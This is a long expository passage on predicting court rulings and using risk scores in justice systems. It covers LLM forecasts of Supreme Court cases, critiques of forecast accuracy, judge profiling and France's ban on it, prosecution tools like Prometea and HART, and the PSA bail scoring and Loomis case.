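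Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from that term. All four models were released before the term began, so the rulings came after their original training. The models were surprisingly accurate in some respects, but much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than from anything specific to the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

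A smaller experiment on the previous term had a similar result. A popular model given the briefs in each case predicted unanimous rulings 21% of the time, but 42% were unanimous, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. But a model that predicts party-line votes will be least useful in cases where the law leads the justices to agree.

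A model trained specifically on the Court has done better. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) took a neural network of the type behind chatbots and trained it further on fifteen years of Supreme Court filings, oral arguments and decisions. Stiglitz held back the term that began in October 2024 for testing. The model predicted 82% of that term's case outcomes correctly, compared with 76% for a crowd of human forecasters. Because the network had already been trained on general text, a clean test also requires that this text predate the rulings.

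The crowd was better at individual votes, with 80% right against the model's 74%. A forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still misjudge the justice whose vote decides it. The six-point lead on outcomes is also small, amounting to three or four cases, since the Court hears only about 60 a term. The model did best on June rulings, often the most controversial of the year, and got 90% of them right. If, as Stiglitz infers, these cases divide the justices along familiar lines, they may be easy to forecast even when they are hard to decide.

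Most courts differ greatly from the Supreme Court, which has nine well-known judges and a public record of almost everything. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses a more realistic design for ordinary disputes, based on 102,721 American civil cases. At each new filing, a model uses the record so far to estimate the chances of a win, a loss or a settlement, and the researchers check its estimates on later cases.

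### What 80% accuracy tells a judge

In a made-up example, a court decides 1,000 appeals and dismisses 750. A forecasting tool tested on these appeals produces the following results.

| Forecast | Court dismissed | Court allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dismissed" | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| "Allowed" | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, so its vendor can advertise 80% accuracy, but forecasting "dismissed" in every case would be right 75% of the time. The tool's forecasts of "dismissed" are right 82% of the time (700 out of 850), and its forecasts of "allowed" 67% (100 out of 150). People with a winning case have the most reason to worry, because the tool wrongly forecasts dismissal for 150 of the 250 successful appeals.

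Real forecasting models can be far more uneven than this in how well they predict different outcomes. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reports that a model of European human rights cases had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 for claims that succeeded and only 10 for claims that failed.

Suppose a new appeal arrives and the forecast is "dismissed". Bex and Prakken, two Dutch researchers on AI and law, argue that this almost never justifies telling the judge there is an 82% chance that a typical colleague would dismiss the appeal.

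They argue that the 82% describes past cases and carries over to future ones only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the tool was right for the right reasons. A new statute could change those grounds overnight, and the last condition failed with the employment tribunal summaries because they contained phrases that gave away the outcome.

Even if all three conditions hold, the 82% figure describes a large group of cases, and the judge has to decide one. Bex and Prakken compare this to an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. Somebody who knows nothing else should expect to draw a red ball. But if the person who filled the urn put the red balls in first and never shook it, the ball on top is almost certainly blue. A judge who has read the file is like somebody who knows how the urn was filled. She knows things about the case that are not reflected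 in the 82%, and she is not allowed to assume that they are irrelevant.

The 850 forecasts of "dismissed" might cover 600 plain cases and 250 hard ones. If the tool is right in 590 of the plain cases and 110 of the hard ones, it is still right in 700 overall, or 82%. But it is right in 98% of the plain cases and only 44% of the hard ones, so in a hard case a forecast of "dismissed" is wrong more often than right. The judge must read the file and think about it to find out which kind of case she has, and by then she hardly needs the forecast.

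One remedy is to publish separate figures for narrower groups of cases, which Bex and Prakken think is a good idea in theory. But somebody has to decide which differences between cases matter, and that is already legal analysis. The groups also soon become too small for reliable statistics.

Another remedy is to use the probability that many models calculate for each case. Bex and Prakken object that a model can be very confident and wrong. Stiglitz's model partly meets this objection because it is well calibrated: when it puts an outcome at 75%, the outcome occurs about 75% of the time. But that figure is accurate only on average, across all the cases the model rates at 75%, and the judge may know something about her case that sets it apart from the rest.

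A judge decides a case, while a forecaster estimates what the judge will decide. If the judge gets the law wrong and the software predicted that ruling, its forecast still counts as correct. As Bex and Prakken put it, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." Doctors are willing to consult software that recognises skin cancer better than they do, but that software does the same job as the doctor, and a laboratory can examine the cells to find out which of them was right. No laboratory test can settle who was right about the law.

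Bex and Prakken argue convincingly against treating the forecast as the normal result, from which a judge needs a special reason to depart. Their argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore forecasts altogether, because a judge can be mistaken about what her colleagues would do, and a surprising forecast might lead her to reread the file. They fear that it would more often make judges intellectually lazy. Only experiments with judges can show which effect is stronger, and they found that researchers rarely test such tools on real users.

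### Would forecasts make judges more consistent?

People who want judges to use forecasts often argue that it would make rulings more consistent, and there is some evidence that rulings are inconsistent now. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate, a question on which French law gives judges very little guidance. The ideal experiment would have put identical files before different judges, but recruiting judges proved impractical, so Zambrano simulated them by training a separate model on the past rulings of each of 13 judges and a general model on the rulings of many others.

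The best single-judge model reached an F1 score of almost 93%, against about 83% for the general model, even though the general model was trained on at least fourteen times as many rulings. A model trained on one judge's rulings did not work well on another's. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity affects the outcome. To comply with the French ban on profiling judges, the study replaced the judges' names with dictionary words.

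This is weaker than a real experiment. A language model extracted the facts from the written rulings, so each simulated judge learned from the real judge's own account of the family. Most of the judges also sat in a single city, and some of the differences between them could reflect local families or lawyers. The scores are also less impressive given that the child went to live with the mother in 67% of the rulings.

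Earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights has a similar weakness. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted its rulings with 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames. But the judge elected for the accused country normally sits on the case, so a surname may reveal the country as well as the judge's leanings.

Even if judges do differ, forecasts would not necessarily help. In a second paper from 2021, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken point out that "consistency" can mean several things, one of which is that any two judges would decide the same case in the same way. Courts could guarantee this by ordering every judge to follow the same tool. In the example of the 1,000 appeals, they would then dismiss 850 instead of 750. The tool's accuracy would rise from 80% to 100% without any change to the tool, and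 150 people who would have won before a human judge would lose.

Consistency might instead mean treating similar cases alike. A forecast alone does not show the judge which cases are similar, and a text model may measure similarity differently from the way a lawyer would judge it. Two appeals can have almost identical wording, differing only in that one arrived a day before the deadline and the other a day after.

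Another kind of consistency matters to a gambler, who wants to be right as often as possible and doesn't mind which bets fail. A bank thinks like this when it uses statistics to grant loans, because it cares about its total losses, but the customer wants the bank to look at her own circumstances. Bex and Prakken accept that there would be no objection in principle to courts following forecasts if a country's main aim was for its courts to make fewer mistakes overall, and if research showed that following forecasts achieved this. They regard this as a choice of legal policy, and think that most court procedure now aims at justice in the individual case. Pasquale and Cashwell's article had already raised the worry that courts would judge people by general statistics instead of the merits of their case.

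Testing whether a tool makes fewer mistakes than judges would be hard. Researchers could not do it by counting how often the tool agrees with them, so they would need some other way to identify a wrong ruling.

Bex and Prakken see more promise in a tool that explains its forecast in legal terms. A judge could then treat the explanation like a law journal article and adopt the argument if it is good, regardless of how often the tool has been right. A tool used this way is no longer valuable for its forecasts.

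### Law as prophecy

The idea that law is a matter of forecasting is older than computers. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as prophecies of what the courts will in fact do. He asked readers to view it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to stay out of prison. Such a man wants to know what will happen to him, and so does a client who pays a lawyer for advice. If law consisted only of these predictions, a sufficiently accurate forecaster would know it as well as any judge.

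In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart replied to Holmes from the judge's point of view. A judge deciding whether Daniel stays in jail treats the rule on bail as a standard she ought to follow and as her justification for the result. She isn't trying to guess what she will do. Hart didn't deny that outsiders can forecast rulings, but he objected that Holmes's description leaves out what the rule means to the people who apply it.

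The difference between forecasting a decision and making it is clear when a judge makes a mistake. When a judge ignores a clear rule, lawyers say that she got the law wrong. If the rule were only a forecast of how judges behave, they could say only that the forecast was wrong. Similarly, a judge who learns that most of her colleagues would detain Daniel still has to decide whether they would be right.

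Judges often forecast each other's decisions, as a defender of Holmes could point out. Trial judges think about what will survive an appeal. When American federal judges have to apply a state's law on a point that the state's own courts have not settled, they try to predict how the state's highest court would rule. But these forecasts depend on some court deciding the point for other reasons. The highest court can't find the answer by forecasting its own decision, because whatever it forecast would come true.

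A court that replaced its judges with a forecaster would be in the same position. It would have no new human rulings to update the forecaster with and no independent results to test it against. If parliament passed a new tenancy law, for instance, the forecaster would have no past rulings on it to learn from. Human judges could decide a random sample of cases to supply new rulings, but the forecaster would then depend on the people it was supposed to replace.

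Forecasts could slow the law's development even if judges still decide every case. Stiglitz warns that parties may settle cases that would probably fail under current law but might have led a court to change it. Courts have some control over this because they supply the data for the forecasts. For example, they can choose how early to announce which judges will hear a case.

### Software that applies the law directly

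None of these arguments applies to software that doesn't forecast decisions. When the German payment order system rejects an interest rate above the legal maximum, it compares two numbers rather than estimating what a judge would think. Whether its answer is right depends only on the statute.

This approach has problems when the parties disagree. Medvedeva and McBride discuss a program that works through a decision tree on the right to a fair trial, built from the factors that the European Court of Human Rights considers. To apply it to a new case, the user has to answer a series of difficult questions that only a judge can settle with authority. If one question were whether a defendant had enough time to prepare, and the parties disagreed about that, the user would have to resolve the dispute.

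Language models can answer such questions themselves. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide an appeal, not to guess how a court had decided it. Although the model produces text by estimating the next word, a court could use that text as a decision rather than a forecast. A perfect forecast would repeat the judge's mistakes, whereas a model that applies the law to the file could give a better ruling than the judge. The difference between forecasting and deciding is therefore no reason to bar such a model from deciding cases, though the argument from responsibility still applies.

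## How lawyers and prosecutors use forecasts

A forecast that repeats a judge's mistakes is of little use to the judge, but it can help a lawyer whose client wants to know what the judge will do, rightly or wrongly, before he spends money on a lawsuit. Prosecutors also use forecasts, and they have more power to act on them. A prosecutor who drops a case, or sends a suspect to a rehabilitation scheme instead of court, usually settles the matter before any judge sees it.

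### What legal analytics products forecast

Software companies sell lawyers statistics and forecasts drawn from court records. Cesta (2024) observes in *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics* that firms such as Lex Machina and Premonition promise help with strategy rather than better legal arguments. A lawyer might use their figures to decide whether to sue, which court to choose, or when to settle.

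The American company Pre/Dicta makes some of the boldest claims. Its main product forecasts how federal judges will rule on a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a lawsuit early, typically because the claim would fail in law even if the alleged facts were true. According to a promotional piece on LexBlog, the user enters only the case's docket number, and the software looks up the type of claim, the parties and the lawyers. LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025) reports that the company trained its models on 15 million federal cases, with 50 to 100 data points for each. The data on judges include their education, political affiliation and net worth. The software might show, for instance, that wealthy judges from Ivy League universities in one region tend to side with large companies in a certain industry.

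Of these factors, only the type of claim concerns the law, although judges are supposed to decide a motion to dismiss on a legal question. If the forecasts are as accurate as Pre/Dicta says, these rulings can be predicted with little information about the law, which is an uncomfortable finding about judges.

The evidence for Pre/Dicta's forecasts comes from the company itself. It claimed 86.7% accuracy at launch, and LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022) quotes its founder as saying that the figure fell by only three points for newly appointed judges, because the software could match them with similar colleagues. A year later the company claimed 85%. By then it had added four kinds of motion, including requests to certify a class action, but LawNext's *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Into New Motion Types and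 Case Timelines* (2023) notes that for these it modelled likely outcomes and did not predict a result. No independent test of the 85% figure seems to be public. A buyer would also need to know how often judges grant motions to dismiss, as a baseline.

A lawyer choosing between arguments needs a different kind of forecast, one based on what the lawyers wrote. *Does Lawyering Matter?*, a study of 444 employment cases in American federal courts, used both sides' briefs to predict rulings on summary judgment, where a judge decides a case without a trial. The researchers measured features such as sentence length, the use of words like "obviously" and which precedents each side cited. But a feature that predicts success may only be a sign of a good lawyer or a strong case, so deleting "obviously" from a weak brief will probably not make it succeed.

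### Whether to sue and when to settle

Suppose a claimant demands €100,000, a trial would cost each side €15,000, and each side pays its own costs whoever wins. If both care only about the average financial result, the claimant should be willing to sue whenever her chance of winning is above 15%. At 40%, for example, she would receive €40,000 on average, or €25,000 after her costs.

If she doesn't have €15,000, she could turn to a litigation funder, an investor who pays a claimant's costs in return for a share of any winnings. A funder that asks for 30% of the award would receive €30,000 if she won and nothing if she lost, so it needs a 50% chance of winning to break even. If her chance were accurately forecast at 40%, the funder would refuse her claim even though it is worth bringing. Pre/Dicta quotes the news site Axios in its advertising as saying that AI tools could "reshape which cases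 are funded and make it to court". Funders' use of forecasts could help poor claimants with strong cases and shut out those whose cases are merely decent.

Once a lawsuit is under way, a forecast can bring the two sides closer together. Suppose a claimant seeking €100,000 thinks she has an 80% chance of winning. She expects €80,000 on average from a trial, minus €15,000 in costs, so she will not settle for less than €65,000. The defendant puts her chance at 40%. He expects to lose €40,000 on average and spend €15,000 on the trial, so he will pay at most €55,000. They can't agree, even though settling would save them a total of €30,000 in trial costs.

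Now suppose that a forecast puts her chance at 60%, and that whoever sees it believes it.

| Who has the forecast | Claimant wants at least | Defendant pays at most | Possible settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €65,000 | €55,000 | None |
| Both | €45,000 | €75,000 | €45,000 to €75,000 |
| Only the claimant | €45,000 | €55,000 | €45,000 to €55,000 |
| Only the defendant | €65,000 | €75,000 | €65,000 to €75,000 |

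In general, a settlement is possible if the gap between the two sides' estimates, multiplied by the sum in dispute, is no more than their combined costs. Here the estimates can differ by up to 30 percentage points. Correcting one side's overconfidence is enough, so the forecast doesn't have to persuade both sides.

In this example, either party would do better by sharing the forecast than by keeping it secret. If the parties split the difference, they settle at €60,000 when both have the forecast. A claimant who alone has it gets only €50,000, because the defendant still thinks her case is weak, and a defendant who alone has it pays €70,000. But people have good reason to distrust a forecast from an opponent, because opponents are unlikely to share forecasts that hurt their own case.

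A party does gain by keeping its forecast secret when the other side is too pessimistic. For example, an injured cyclist might put her chance of winning at 30% and so accept anything above €15,000. The defendant's insurer knows that the chance is 60% and would pay up to €75,000. It offers €20,000 and she accepts, although going to trial was worth €45,000 to her after costs.

Insurers are well placed to do this because they see thousands of similar claims, whereas most injured people bring one. Predict.Law, an American company that forecasts personal injury cases, tries to reduce this advantage by pooling anonymised case histories from claimants' law firms. According to Stanford CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026), it also aims to let firms accept smaller claims they used to turn away as uneconomical. Cesta reports that legal scholars fear analytics will mostly help litigants who already have the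 most resources, but thinks falling prices could have the opposite effect. Pooled data would help the cyclist only if she had a lawyer whose firm took part.

A wrong forecast can also lead to a settlement. If the cyclist's real chance had been 40% and both sides had believed the 60%, they might have settled at €60,000, about €20,000 more than with a correct forecast. Neither would have found out, because a settled case has no court ruling to compare with the forecast.

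### Profiling judges

Many courts assign cases at random, which limits the use of knowing that a particular judge is sympathetic. But once a court has assigned the case, the judge's record can affect the settlement and can also become evidence against the judge.

In 2015 Judge Alexander Street of Australia's Federal Circuit Court rejected a request to review a migration decision. The applicant appealed, alleging bias, and submitted a sworn statement that the judge had rejected 252 of 254 such requests. The appeal failed. Four years later, researchers at Macquarie University found that he had rejected 830 of 844 requests and that higher courts had overturned 91 of these rulings. The court then announced that he was receiving mentoring. Cesta, who recounts the episode, adds that a 2022 study of 30 judges again found him far from the median.

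A high rejection rate doesn't prove bias, since most of the requests might have been weak. The 91 reversals are better evidence of a problem, because in each case other judges reviewed the ruling and found it wrong. The rejection rate was still useful because it gave people a reason to look more closely.

In 2016 a French tax lawyer who publishes as pommedeterresautee launched a free website, SupraLegem, with a friend who was a machine learning engineer. It showed how often individual administrative judges rejected foreigners' challenges to orders to leave the country. The differences between judges were very large and stable from year to year. In *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*, the lawyer recalls sending slides to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, before publishing, but nobody answered because the court's browser could not open them. The two men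 closed the site after judges protested.

In March 2019 the French parliament made it a crime to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council approved the ban in *Décision n° 2019-778 DC* (2019). McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions* explains that the Council feared statistics on individual judges would encourage litigants to choose their court or judge strategically and so alter how justice works.

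The French ban still allows statistics on a whole court, a chamber or a type of case, and it allows publishing judgments with the judge's name. A reader may go through all of a judge's rulings but may not count them up to compare the judge with a colleague. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) objects that the ban also covers ordinary legal scholarship on how a particular judge reasons.

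Supporters of the ban worry mainly about pressure and safety. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, by pommedeterresautee, says that an official report before the law warned of people targeting judges and running personal campaigns against them. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, says it warned parliament in vain about the risks of releasing names at all. Judges who know someone is scoring them might also start ruling with the score in mind. Cesta finds this plausible but knows of no study that measures it. When researchers surveyed 142 Australian judges about threats to their independence, none mentioned analytics.

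The argument for scrutinizing individual judges is that whether someone may stay in a country can depend on which judge is assigned the case, and figures for a whole court don't reveal this. In a court that rejects 60% of challenges, every judge may reject about 60%, or some may reject 20% and others almost everything. A country could let researchers publish each judge's rate under a pseudonym, while a body within the judiciary kept the list of real names and looked into the outliers. That would reveal the problem while protecting judges from public rankings. It would not have helped the Australian applicant, who needed a figure about a named judge. In France, even a pseudonymous study like Zambrano's is legally risky, because on Cesta's reading an analyst may not use identity data at all, even to sort rulings by judge.

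The French government's criminal justice bill reopened the question in 2026. One article would have hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks in all court rulings released as open data, to stop people profiling them with generative AI. Deputies in the National Assembly voted to delete the article through an amendment dated 23 June. In *Amendement N° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued that wealthy private companies could rebuild the missing information while citizens and independent researchers could not. The article could still have been restored after the vote, because a joint committee of both houses had yet to settle the final text. Parliament adopted that text on 9 July (Sénat, *Séance du 9 juillet 2026*, 2026).

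### Forecasts before a case reaches court

Prometea, an AI system from Buenos Aires, predicts the answer to a legal case. The city's prosecution service began developing it in 2017, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *PROMETEA* (2020). When a staff member enters a case number, the software finds the lower courts' rulings in the case, compares them with past cases, and proposes the answer the office gave in similar circumstances. It then drafts the legal opinion, which a person checks.

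The main account of Prometea is *PROMETEA* (2020) by Corvalán, one of its creators and a deputy attorney general of the city. He reports that the software predicts the solution in under 20 seconds with a 96% success rate in cases on housing, education and work, and that it lets the office prepare 1,000 opinions on housing rights in 45 days instead of 174. Most of this work does not involve charging anyone, but Prometea also drafts decisions to suspend the prosecution of drink-drivers, where it does affect whether a defendant faces trial.

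Corvalán describes another test in more detail, and its results are less impressive. In 2019 his team tried the system on 18 files from civil courts in the surrounding province, to see whether it could detect if something had broken the causal link between a traffic accident and the damage. It correctly set aside two files that had nothing to do with traffic. It was right on 15 of the other 16, answering each time that the link was unbroken. Its one different answer was wrong, so a program that always answered "unbroken" would have done at least as well on those 16 files.

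Speed is easier to demonstrate, and it matters to someone waiting for a decision on housing. But Prometea's method could also preserve an office's errors, because when it proposes an old answer and the prosecutor signs it, that answer gains another precedent.

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used forecasts of suspects' conduct rather than of court rulings. It developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. They trained the tool on the force's records from 2008 to 2012, and it rated people under arrest as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Custody officers, the police officers in charge of detained suspects, received the rating. According to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, a moderate rating made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a scheme in which people accused of less serious offences signed a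 four-month contract and avoided prosecution if they kept to it.

In a trial that began in 2013, HART's low-risk forecasts were right 98% of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88%, according to ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*. Those figures leave out the moderate rating, which made suspects eligible for Checkpoint. Later research found the tool slightly more accurate overall than custody sergeants (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). An officer who already knew the suspect might not have gained much from such a small advantage.

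*Checkpoint* (Weir, Kilili and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of whether the scheme itself reduced reoffending among people with a moderate HART rating. The trial could not show whether the rating had picked the right people, because it did not offer the scheme to people with a high rating.

Durham's police profiled more than 12,000 people before they stopped using HART in 2021. The force said it took too many resources to keep the model up to date and in line with ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* criticises the tool for being trained on arrests, which depend partly on where the police choose to look. If officers respond to a high rating by watching someone more closely, they are more likely to arrest that person again, and the next version of the model will be trained on that arrest as if it confirmed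 the rating.

Shanghai's "206" system checks the evidence in criminal cases. The city's high court began developing it in 2017 with the technology company iFlytek, and police, prosecutors and judges all use it. It compares a case file with a list of the evidence required for that kind of offence and warns of gaps or contradictions, such as a confession that conflicts with a forensic report. Officials then decide whether to continue with the case. No independent evaluation seems to be public. The warnings could stop a weak case before it seriously harms the accused, but they could also let investigators conceal a contradiction that the defence would have wanted to know about.

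Newer tools in Latin America mostly help prosecutors handle documents. Fiscal HeredIA, built by Chile's prosecution service, extracts names, telephone numbers and bank accounts from large files and links them, and prosecutors can search the results by meaning as well as by exact words. In Argentina, the think tank CIPPEC (2026) describes the change as "from Prometea to ChatGPT". Since September 2025, the Ministerio Público de la provincia de Buenos Aires' *Marco normativo y estratégico para la adopción responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) has set binding rules on generative AI for the province's prosecutors. The service is introducing the technology through its own platform, ChatIA. A prosecutor who asked a chatbot whether a case was worth pursuing would get a kind of forecast, but one with no claimed success rate.

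Other tools come closer to the charging decision. *Inteligencia Artificial en los Ministerios Públicos* (2025), from CEJA, a justice research centre in Chile, describes how AI can read a new complaint, identify the possible offence and suggest dismissing it, for example because the time limit for prosecution has passed. AI can also estimate the chance of winning, which may influence which cases prosecutors pursue and how hard. CEJA disputes the usual view that sorting complaints is low-risk, because dropping a case has legal effects and the law makes prosecutors responsible for it. A wrongly suggested dismissal harms the victim, and the suspect has no reason to complain about it.

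CEJA also warns that even when a prosecutor formally makes the decision, developers may already have made part of it, less visibly, by choosing which factors such a tool considers.

### What a defendant can challenge

Suppose the police who arrested Daniel had used a tool like HART, in a diversion scheme that accepted burglary suspects, and it had rated him as high risk, partly because of the court date he missed. The officer would have charged him, whereas with a moderate rating he could have signed a contract and gone back to the warehouse. His lawyer could have shown the hospital letter to the bail judge, but the judge could only have released him until trial, not admitted him to the scheme. The trial would then have been about whether he committed the burglary, not whether the police should have diverted him.

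A ban on solely automated decisions would not help Daniel, because an officer made the decision. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to interfere with a decision to prosecute, partly because they regard it as the prosecutor's responsibility and partly because the defendant will get a trial anyway. That reasoning does not account for the harm a charge does to someone who would otherwise have avoided court. The prospect of a trial also does not help people who accept diversion, since they agree to conditions without a court testing the evidence against them.

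CEJA wants prosecution services to record how they use these systems and to give people a way to challenge the results. This would help Daniel only if it happened before he was charged. The police would have to tell his lawyer that they had used a forecast and what information it was based on, and someone with the power to change the decision would have to read the letter. Outsiders would also need figures on what happened to people after each rating. Durham Constabulary has not released data on how many people it diverted or charged after a HART assessment, so nobody outside the force can tell how often a high rating led to someone going to court.

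## Risk scores put before judges in bail and sentencing

Daniel's imaginary court gave the judge a score without showing how the program had produced it. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the most widely used bail tools in the United States, is more open. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists every factor in the tool and the points each one carries, so a defence lawyer can check a client's score by hand. By 2019, courts in New Jersey, Kentucky, Arizona and Utah used the PSA statewide, and many counties elsewhere used it too.

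### Scoring a defendant

The foundation's researchers began with 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. They used about half of these, according to Stanford Law School (2019), leaving out incomplete records and people who had stayed in jail until trial. They searched hundreds of facts about the defendants for those that best predicted a missed hearing, a new arrest, or a new arrest for a violent crime. They kept nine, all from official records. Interviews about matters such as work and housing did not improve the predictions.

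The researchers set the weights using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. It gives an odds ratio for each factor. If the ratio for a pending charge were 2, people with a pending charge would have twice the odds of a new arrest as people without one, if all other factors were the same. The researchers rounded the ratios so that staff could score people easily.

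Suppose police in New Jersey arrest Ryan, who is 22, for stealing a laptop worth $900. He is awaiting trial on an earlier shoplifting charge and has one past conviction, for a minor offence. He has never served a jail sentence. Eight months ago he missed a hearing, and the court issued a warrant. The points below follow *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that helps courts use the tool. A dash means that the factor does not count toward that score.

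| Factor | Ryan | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent charge and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanor (minor) conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Past felony (serious) conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Past conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
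| Past violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Hearings missed in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Hearings missed before that | None | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

The last row comes from a conversion table, which turns 3 or 4 points for missed hearings into a score of 4, and 7 or 8 points for new arrests into a score of 5. The violence flag is set only at 4 points or more.

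Almost half of Ryan's points for a new arrest come from the shoplifting charge, which nobody has proved. His age adds two more. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, the same record would have given him a score of 4 instead of 5. Any point system has cutoffs like this, but a judge who sees only the final score can't tell that a defendant is close to one.

Daniel would do better under the PSA than in his imaginary court. He is 24, and his missed court date adds only one point because it was more than two years ago. If his earlier case ended without a conviction, he would score 2 out of 6 for missed hearings and 1 out of 6 for a new arrest. His hospital letter still wouldn't affect the score. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff ignore a hearing that a defendant missed because he was in custody, but they may not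 use anything he reports about himself. Daniel's lawyer would have to raise the surgery with the judge.

### From a score to a recommendation

In the developers' data, 48% of released people who scored 5 out of 6 had a new arrest before their cases ended, so a 5 does not mean a five-in-six chance of arrest. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* gives a local rate of 26% for the same score. Tuolumne County (2024), in California, uses 45%, close enough to the developers' figure that it may come from a template. Rates can differ between places because people behave differently, police make arrests more readily, or judges release different people.

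Courts then use a local table to turn the scores into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises a team of local officials, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, to choose a level of supervision for each pair of scores. New Jersey's table recommends releasing someone with Ryan's scores under its third level of monitoring. He would see an officer in person every other week and speak to one by phone every other week. The same scores put him at level 4 of 5 in the City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix*.

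New Jersey's staff apply several other rules before they look at the grid. The New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out twelve steps. A murder charge or certain gun charges lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. A score of 6 on either scale has the same effect if the current charge is serious enough for detention. So does having two earlier arrests whose charges were still pending at the time of the new offence. The last rule adds a distinction that the PSA leaves out, since the PSA gives Ryan three points whether he has one pending charge or five.

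None of these rules applies to Ryan. But if a court had once sentenced him to a month in jail, he would have two more points and a score of 6 for a new arrest, and the recommendation would change from release to detention. In the developers' data, 48% of people with his current score were arrested, compared with 55% of people with a 6. The other 45% of people with a 6 were not arrested. On the scale for missed hearings, 60% of people with a 6 did not miss one.

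Regression can estimate those percentages but cannot determine how much risk justifies jail. Most of the choices made after the weights are set, and some made before, are policy decisions.

| Step | Who decides | Statistics or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict arrests rather than convictions | The developers | Policy, partly driven by what records exist |
| Pick nine factors from hundreds | The developers, from the data | Mostly statistics |
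| Set the points | The developers, by regression and rounding | Mostly statistics |
| Group the points into six scores | The developers | Some of each |
| Choose supervision for each pair of scores | Local officials | Policy |
| Recommend detention at a score of 6 | New Jersey's courts | Policy |
| List charges that override the scores | Legislators and courts | Policy |

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports the PSA, disagrees with New Jersey about detention. Its *Promoting Success* advises that a local table "should never include detention", because the law determines who is eligible for detention and the table is meant for people a judge has already decided to release. New Jersey's politicians have also changed the recommendations without changing the score itself. A law of June 2022, described by New Jersey Courts (2022), requires staff to recommend no release for listed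 gun offences. Earlier, the New Jersey Attorney General's *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* lowered from 4 to 3 the score at which prosecutors should normally seek a warrant rather than a summons.

Even the wording of a recommendation can affect a case. New Jersey's original form for the riskiest defendants mentioned both detention and release on strict conditions, though officials meant detention to be the preferred option. A trial judge, who had not yet received their explanation, released a defendant known as C.W. on conditions (New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, 2017). The court administration then changed the wording to "No Release Recommended".

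### Loomis and the secret formula

COMPAS is much harder to check because its maker, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the leading case on whether a judge may use such a risk score in sentencing.

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials gave the judge a report with COMPAS scores attached. These scores rate the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

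The judge nevertheless cited them. In ruling out probation, he mentioned the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. A defendant is entitled to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not test the score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe had weighted the facts. He compared his case to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full.

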